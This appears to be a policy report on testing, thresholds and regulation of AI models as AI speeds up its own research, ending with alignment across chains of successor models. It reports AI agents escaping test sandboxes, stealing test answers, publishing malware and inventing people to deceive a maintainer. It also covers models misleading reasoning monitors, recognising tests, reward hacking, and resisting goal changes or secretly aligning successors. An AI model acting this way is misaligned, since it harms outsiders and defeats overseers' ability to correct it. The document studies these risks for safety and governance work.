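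When a company tests a single copy of a model and then runs thousands as a research team, the copies can also behave together in ways the tests did not reveal. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Each was supposed to work alone, but they coordinated through an improvised message board.

### What happens during eight weeks of testing

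Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose testing takes eight weeks, from the final snapshot to the release decision, while the company keeps developing its next model.

| Pace of progress | Points gained in eight weeks | Time this took at the old pace | Testing time that would keep the gain at about 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
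| 14 points a year | 2 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 16 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ten times as fast | 21 | A year and a half | Less than 6 days |

The doubled pace is close to what METR found at Anthropic in October 2026. At this speed, the tested model is somewhat weaker than the company's newest one but still similar to it. At ten times the old pace, test results would be nearly useless as a guide to the newest system. A gap of 21 points is about the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, and nobody could have judged the risks of the second by testing the first.

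The company could instead stop development until the results arrive, so that they still apply to its best model. But the faster the pace of progress, the further it would fall behind a rival that does not wait. An eight-week wait now puts a company about two points behind. At ten times the pace it would be 21 points behind, so the company would be most tempted to shorten the tests when it most needed them.

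### Tests that no longer tell models apart

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a much stronger model could hardly score higher. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. For Mythos 5.1, it therefore also considered the model's weaknesses compared with human researchers, internal measures of how much AI speeds up research, and the trend in overall capability. This evidence is useful but leaves more to the judgement of the company's own staff.

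Saturation also affects other tests. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets.

Developers can write harder tests, but this takes time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. By late 2025, leading models could complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones. Someone has to do each task to measure how long it takes, so a month-long task takes at least a month to time. The time horizon has been doubling about every 131 days. At ten times that rate, it would double about every 13 days, or at least twice before the first person had finished a month-long task.

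Models can also recognise some tests as tests, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Finding a mistake after the successors exist

Companies already discover some failures months late. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. By the end of July, the company had released Opus 4.6 and six more models on Epoch AI's list. If progress were ten times faster, those seven months would contain almost six years of progress at the current rate.

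In this case the delay does not seem to have made later models worse. Anthropic found that its models' tendency to explain away evidence in favour of continuing a task had generally decreased over time. But if the flaw had spread to later models, the company would have had to find it in each of them. It could have gone back to a model from before the mistake, but it would have lost the progress made since.

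Delays of only a few weeks would matter too. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments in the weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If progress were ten times as fast, three weeks would see as much change as about seven months do now.

Some harms outside the company are hard to repair at any speed. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

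### When the test itself does harm

Testers often switch off safeguards to find out the most a model can do. If the test environment fails to contain a capable model, the test can harm outsiders. This happened several times in 2026.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. The models escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and stole answers to the test from Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In the most troubling case, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and it ran on 15 real systems before the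 registry removed it about an hour later. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organizations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

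The conditions were unusual because the models had been told to attack something and lacked the protections that customers' versions have, and some of the tasks appeared to have no permitted solution. Anthropic at first described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. In September, after further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Anthropic replayed the case in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, this time with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

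The cases are also early examples of fast progress making a test unsafe. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. If models gained a year's worth of ability in five weeks, testers would have to reconsider their precautions about ten times as often.

### Safety margins and earlier tests

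A company can allow for late test results by applying stronger safeguards while a model still scores some distance below the threshold. This safety margin has to cover everything that could happen before the next results arrive, as well as measurement errors.

Suppose a company starts a round of tests every 12 weeks, each round takes eight weeks, and the company adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold score on the Epoch index. If a model scores just below the threshold, its successors can improve for 20 weeks before the next results come in. At 14 points a year, they gain about 5 points in that time. Epoch AI's estimates for the best models of mid-2026 are uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, so the threshold has to be about 8 points below the score at which the safeguards are needed.

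If progress were ten times faster, the same schedule would need a margin of 57 points, which is more than the gap between LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023, and Claude Fable 5. The company would have to treat almost every model as dangerous. At the same pace, a one-day test every week would reduce the margin to about 6 points. But real thresholds concern particular abilities, which can rise suddenly while the overall index rises smoothly, so a prudent margin would be wider.

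OpenAI applied a margin of this kind in August 2026. Early tests of an unreleased model called Astra could not rule out that it had reached "Critical", the company's highest threshold for hacking ability, so OpenAI tightened its security without waiting for proof.

Developers also need to start testing before training has finished. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools, so it can do harm before there is a final version to test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that, for models above a certain level of capability, all reinforcement learning involving tools would be monitored. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.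 OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones for evidence of alignment.

The last check has to come before researchers start to rely on the model. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before broader internal use. That is a better time for the main decision than the launch date, because it comes before the model can do much of the work on its successor. A small group still has to use the model first, since some problems appear only in real work. OpenAI's framework had required safeguards during development since 2025, but only for models at the Critical level.

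### Can testing speed up too?

If AI can accelerate research, it can also accelerate testing. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. People spending five minutes on each of those would have needed almost 400 working years. Automated checks can also intervene during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape from its test environment before it takes effect, then ends the task and alerts a person.

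This answer is strongest for digital risks, where a computer can run the test and check the result. Chan and colleagues suggest that in cybersecurity, attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI. Testing could then keep up with an intelligence explosion if the company devotes enough chips to it. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the monitored work.

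Work that depends on people does not speed up in the same way. Some of Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical risk need human testers. Suppose such work takes two of the eight weeks of testing and AI does the rest instantly. At ten times the old pace, capabilities would still rise by about 5 points in those two weeks, more than they would in a full eight weeks at twice the old pace.

Investigations are also slow. AISI stopped its July test within an hour of the first alert, but did not publish its analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack until 23 October, twelve weeks later. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation of Anthropic's incidents sets an initial period of eight weeks.

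Automated checks also have to be reliable. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would not have caught Mythos 5 publishing malicious software. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and this misled the monitors. The company's first automated search had missed the January case. Alignment research also faces the question of whether AI can check AI well enough.

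Another reason for optimism is that a gradual takeoff would leave time to learn from release. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first failures should be small, and developers can correct them before the stakes rise. The events of 2026 partly support this. The known incidents caused limited harm, and Anthropic added tests for the behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

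Learning from release takes calendar time, however small the steps between models are. Anthropic took more than five weeks to go from reviewing its test runs in July to announcing a broad set of changes on 31 August. That was fast enough at the pace of 2026, but at ten times that pace, the same period would contain about as much progress as a year did in 2026. Companies also learn little from release about their most capable systems if they keep those systems for internal research. A gradual takeoff helps if it lasts years and the strongest models soon reach outside users. It helps more if AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general, which Chan and colleagues think is possible.

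When testing cannot keep up, a company can slow development until it does. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken measures such as pausing some training, slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping development.

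## Warning thresholds and rules for automated AI research

A company that intends to slow down when testing falls behind has to decide in advance what would trigger the slowdown, and it records that decision as capability thresholds. Most thresholds concern a single kind of harm, such as help with a biological weapon. Automated AI research does no harm by itself, but it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, so a threshold for it gives early warning of the others.

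### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
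- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so their combined growth is ninefold. At twice the rate, their combined growth would be 81-fold a year.

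Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and complete records of its AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to publish risk reports that at least one outside party has reviewed. The policy separately recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a hostile state could not steal the model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that training has not given it dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in the February version, the company's unconditional commitment at this threshold was to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes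 these as public goals, not hard commitments.

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

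The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and OpenAI must then meet a high standard of security. A model reaches "Critical" if it outperforms human research scientists, or if, for several months, a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

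The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. At the lower level, AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. At the higher level, AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Each level calls for stronger protection against theft of the model. The company also reviews a written argument for the model's safety before release and, if the model has advanced research abilities, before large-scale internal use.

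Anthropic's threshold therefore comes earlier than OpenAI's Critical level but requires less of the company. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below the fivefold speed-up at which OpenAI would halt.

### How Anthropic applied its threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Besides the weaknesses of its staff survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace every researcher. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, and agreed only because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the models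 were not capable enough. That was a reasonable judgement about those models, but it did not show that Anthropic's method would catch a more capable one.

In July, Anthropic revised the threshold to clarify that it is not met if AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that people working without AI would slow to half their old pace, and AI restores the full pace. AI has doubled the speed of research, but the company is progressing no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. This rule makes sense for detecting a runaway feedback loop, but a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress, with all the difficulties of overseeing AI research, and remain below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

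Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first to use the new wording. Anthropic concluded that its models had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below two, while in the private version it said the speed-up might be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had an unreleased model that appeared stronger than its best public one, and that the company was not slowing development broadly.

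In early November, Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The next day, Cotra wrote that METR's measurements of Anthropic's progress suggested the company had crossed it.

### Why the threshold gave no clear answer

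The policy's wording requires more precision than the data allow. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of two lies well inside the range. The policy only requires the cause of a doubling to be plausible, but it sets a less cautious standard for the doubling itself, which Anthropic has to observe or expect. If a plausible doubling were enough, the threshold would already have been met.

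Whether the same measurements meet the threshold also depends on the comparison used. METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration implies that Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Twice that is about 2.4 times the old rate, so a doubled pace would not meet the condition about the rate expected without AI. Cotra's summary mentions only the fastest earlier rate, and a doubled pace is enough on that comparison.

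A threshold based on the rate of progress also gives a late warning, because researchers need several models to establish a trend. Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025, and METR published its estimate thirteen months later. At twice the old pace, the company would have made more than two years' progress in that time. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months. If progress were ten times as fast as before, the company would make two and a half to five years of progress, at the old pace, between reports.

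Anthropic writes the threshold, revises it, decides whether its models have crossed it and chooses what to redact. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The July revision took effect a week before the date when METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave a principled reason for the change, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have made it if doing so had brought the threshold closer.

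The policy includes some checks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and a trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside review. Once a model crosses the threshold, outside reviewers must examine any report whose redactions leave out important evidence. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but now values them, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. An outside body empowered to decide whether the threshold had been met would be a stronger check, because a company can be candid about the evidence and still interpret it in its own favour.

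### Indicators that outsiders could track

A single speed-up figure doesn't show whether people can still understand and correct the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that cover the extent of automation and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

Suppose a company's staff write 2,000 code changes a week, and its reviewers can check 2,000. AI then raises the output to 8,000 changes, and new review tools let the same reviewers check 4,000. Each reviewer is twice as productive, but half the changes now go unchecked. If the company is in a hurry and reviews only 3,000, the number of unchecked changes rises to 5,000. The table shows some indicators that would help reveal this gap.

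| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Success at catching planted sabotage | Whether the company's checks would stop a model told to subvert research | Does not show whether models would try this unprompted |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI helps to choose research priorities, training runs and releases | Someone has to define a major decision |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still check AI's work | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
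| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether errors escape the reviewers | Takes the most effort to collect |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Counts only the attempts that someone detects |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over | Permissions differ between teams and change often |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Can rise for other reasons |

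The indicators are more useful together. Growing use of AI in major decisions is more worrying if defects are also rising. The share of spending that goes to compute is easy to calculate but hard to interpret on its own, because OpenAI's spending on compute was already growing faster than its staff before AI could do much research.

Outsiders can estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. For most of the other indicators they need a company's cooperation, and some could expose commercial secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research, because a single measure of the pace of progress cannot show the difference.

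*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that these figures are hard to act on. No value of any indicator clearly marks the point at which automation becomes excessive, and the companies that publish the figures have not said what value would make them impose limits. Defect rates also lag, because people first have to find the defects. A company could still set a limit in advance, for example by stopping further automation if its reviewers miss more than a tenth of planted sabotage attempts. The exact number would be arbitrary, but a fixed limit would be harder to argue away after a bad result.

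### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until late 2026, outside evaluators mostly depended on what companies chose to send them. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

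Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But readers cannot tell how often a company uses such a veto, because blocked reviews are not published.

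In October, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

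Evaluators inside a company can see a model before its release, question the people who use it, and find evidence that the company didn't think to send. But they can work there only as long as the company allows it, and the public still sees only part of what they find. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Full publication therefore might not have settled how fast the company was accelerating, but it would have let other experts challenge METR's interpretation. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, to obtain what Anthropic knows.

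### What the law requires for internal models

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, dealt most explicitly with models used only inside a company. Both laws date from 2025 and place nearly identical duties on large developers of advanced models:

- They must describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.
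- They must review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
- Their incident reports must state whether an incident involved internal use.
- They must send regulators confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter.

These duties would give regulators some warning, but they do not limit how much research AI may do, and the companies do the assessments themselves. A quarterly summary could also be badly out of date during an intelligence explosion.

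The law is less clear in the European Union. Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU's AI Act probably applies when a company uses an AI system internally within the EU, but nobody has yet tested the Act's limits. The Act exempts research and development done before a system or model goes on the market. A company might argue that this exemption covers a model it never releases, while a regulator might answer that a model doing the company's daily work is already in use. It is even harder to argue that the Act applies if the model runs only in the United States.

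Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that does AI research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast progress is and how companies decide to widen internal use. Governments could also require an independent evaluation before a company uses a new model internally, or place permanent supervisors in some companies, as American regulators already do at nuclear power plants. To spare smaller firms the cost, these rules could apply only to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or exceed a set level.

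### Proposals to slow or stop automated research

Better information alone would not slow automated AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, list several ways governments could control its pace. A government could require adequate monitoring before a company expands automated research, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also make companies run some systems on isolated networks, and plan with data centres how to pause particular research jobs in an emergency.

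A limit on capabilities would need a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate. Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29, so a cap of 15 points a year would roughly restore the old pace. But a company could stay under the cap by testing its best model badly, or by improving abilities that the index does not measure.

A compulsory waiting period would be simpler to define. *Comprehension Audits* mentions a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a minimum delay before a new model may do AI research. Suppose each generation takes three months to build and triples algorithmic efficiency. Four generations a year would raise efficiency 81-fold. If every model had to wait three months before working on its successor, only two generations would fit into a year, and efficiency would rise ninefold. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models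 could keep working during the wait. But testers would at least have three months to examine each new model before it began AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work on its own successors. But Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. It also reports that automating the loop of AI improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei's two positions are consistent, since a company can want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to follow it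 alone. But the plan gives Anthropic a strong financial reason to keep going until such a rule exists.

The objection about competition is strongest against a pause by one company. If the leading company stops for six months and its rivals do not, it loses its lead and the world gains little time. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers every leading developer, although developers in other countries could still catch up. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend research on how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement to slow AI progress. They also want governments to make clear whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly expanding automated research. For both ideas they cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project.

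Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wants to ban recursive self-improvement altogether. A ban would not require anyone to measure a speed-up, but it would have to define what it forbids. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, since AI writes most of the code at companies that build AI, and banning all of it would stop much of their current work. If the ban covered only fully automated research, a company could comply by having employees glance at each decision for a few seconds and approve it. A workable law would probably have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, such as whether to start a large training run, and how much evidence they must examine first.

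Enforcing any of these rules would be difficult because software research uses ordinary chips and leaves little visible trace. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can run a chatbot for customers or thousands of artificial researchers. To distinguish these uses, inspectors would need to see company records or have reliable ways to identify what the chips are doing. The largest training runs are easier to find, but a company can also improve its systems through better tools and many small experiments.

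Any authority strong enough to enforce such rules could also misuse them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except one it favours. Applying the same published limits to all companies and letting courts review exceptions would reduce this danger. Slowing research would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments. But an unchecked intelligence explosion could concentrate power too, by giving one company or government abilities that nobody else could match.

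Chan and colleagues argue that governments need to prepare whichever rules they prefer in advance, because progress in an intelligence explosion would be faster than normal policymaking. A legislature could pass the powers now and specify the evidence that would bring them into force. Like Anthropic, it would then have to choose a trigger that inspectors can measure in time. The waiting period could avoid this problem by applying to every new model from the start, without anyone having to prove that an explosion had begun.

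## Keeping systems aligned when they build their successors

A waiting period would give testers time to examine each new model before it does AI research. But an intelligence explosion would produce many models in a row, each writing code, choosing data or grading answers for the next, so alignment has to hold across all of them. The first system must pursue what people intend, each later one must inherit that aim from a less capable predecessor, and all of them must still act on it in situations that no earlier test covered.

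Those situations could be very unlike today's. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Members' suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they were imagining different outcomes. AI might stay mostly in the digital world, it might run its own factories and robots, or it might think in concepts that people cannot follow. In the last case, people could no more give useful feedback than a dog could advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

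People can correct a chain of AI systems that build their successors only while they take part in it. Conitzer argues that once the chain runs without them, the initial system is either aligned or not, and that this includes any AI assigned to align the later ones. Formally approving each successor may not count as taking part. Judges already tend to defer to an opaque "high-risk" label on a defendant, and pushing back against a superhuman AI's case for its successor would be much harder.

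### Would a system keep its goals?

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. A system needs no survival instinct to do this. Suppose it always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paper clips. If someone changed its goal to making staples, it would make fewer paper clips, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and thought designers could counteract such tendencies.

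If the first system had the right goals, it would try to pass them on to its successors. But a system with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to resist correction. Some people hope to trick such a system into repairing itself by making it falsely believe that it already wants a good future for people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls this idea foolish. A system clever enough to rebuild its goals that way would probably notice the trick.

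*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test in which a model imagines designing its successor. The model must choose between aligning the successor with the official specification, at the risk of losing its own preferences, and secretly aligning the successor with itself while making it look compliant. It answers with a single letter, which is weak evidence of what it would do in real research, especially if it recognises the test.

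A system that tries to preserve its goals may also fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives two reasons: the system may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down exactly, and a useful successor must be free to act in ways its predecessor cannot foresee. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that even if a system's goals stay the same, its true performance can fall when it improves itself against an imperfect measure. For example, if a company keeps whichever new model scores best on an honesty test, later models may get better at sounding honest while becoming less honest.

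### Trusting a successor cleverer than oneself

Nobody can predict every action of a system more intelligent than they are, so they need a more general reason to trust it. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games.

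Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to make such trust rigorous in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, whose properties repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. Benja Fallenstein and Soares continued the work in 2015. They wanted an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable, according to *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

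The early work considered an agent that acts only if it can prove the action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same rules, the agent would in effect be guaranteeing its own proofs.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent logical system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it can prove is true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any such system: if it can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. For example, an agent that could prove this guarantee for the statement "releasing this virus is safe" could then prove that releasing the virus is safe, without examining the virus.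 If it could prove the guarantee for every statement, it could prove anything, including that 1 equals 2, so its proofs would be worthless.

The agent can still vouch for a successor with weaker rules. But if every generation has to be weaker than the last, an agent that starts with 50 levels of trust has none left after 50 successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that avoid this decline. Avoiding Löb's theorem can cause a different failure, which *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. If an agent must press a button once, on any day, and trusts its future self without a good reason, it can put the task off every day and never press the button.

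Löb's theorem rules out one kind of complete certification, but not well-founded trust. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. Companies today accept a new model because of test results, which never amount to proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They prove that some such agents would never prefer to modify themselves. In one proof, the agent chooses all its actions in advance, so it never has to trust a cleverer version of itself. Another proof assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They say that such theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice.

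### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". If a weak system is misaligned, its developers can fix it and try again, but a misaligned system able to take over would not let them. In a chain of successors, the critical try is the first handover that produces a system able to take over, and people might not know which handover that is.

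Christiano agreed in 2022 that the critical try must succeed, but argued that developers can learn beforehand by provoking failures in weaker systems and seeing which remedies work. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 fits both views, since its tests missed a failure that the company later learned from. Ord warns that larger jumps in capability between releases would remove the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems.

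In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares added another reason to expect failure. He argued that abilities generalize further than alignment. A system with false beliefs about physics will fail at many different tasks, so whatever improves its beliefs in one field tends to help in others. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong aim, because a system can pursue it just as effectively as a right one. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants on the savannah. Their abilities later took them to the moon, but their aims diverged from what evolution had selected for, as their use of contraception shows.

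A small experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which the law professor Peter Salib describes, shows the same pattern. They rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still moved around competently. But it had learned to value keys, so it collected every one before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

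*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that evolution's aim has generalized quite far, since most people still want children, usually their own. It also cites experiments in which models trained to follow instructions on English questions also followed them in programming and in other languages. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human abilities leapt ahead because culture let people pass on what they learned, which evolution alone could not do. AI training already passes on what earlier generations learned, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

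The reply to the book also disputes that anyone must align a system far more capable than themselves. It argues that each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, and that the effort available for checking would grow with capability. One commenter objected that this assumes the first system is already trustworthy, and that training rewards whatever looks right to the judges. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand learned to appear to hold a ball without holding it, because the people grading it could not tell the difference. The reply's author answered that the first system would need to be trustworthy only on research tasks similar to those in its training, not in every situation.

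Small steps between each system and its successor make each handover less uncertain. But they also require more handovers, so even rare failures can add up.

### A model of fifty handovers

Suppose that each time an AI system builds its successor, the successor keeps the intended aims with probability 0.99. The chance that the aims last through two handovers is about 0.98, but through fifty it is only 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If people find and repair nine in ten faults before each new system starts work on its own successor, the chance of losing the aims at each handover falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance that they last through fifty handovers then rises to 0.999^50, or about 0.95.

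These inputs are illustrative rather than measured. The calculation also assumes that the first system is aligned, that every handover carries the same risk independently of the others, and that a fault that escapes repair is permanent. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Aims kept after 50 handovers, no repair | With nine faults in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
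| Basic model | 0.61 | 0.95 |
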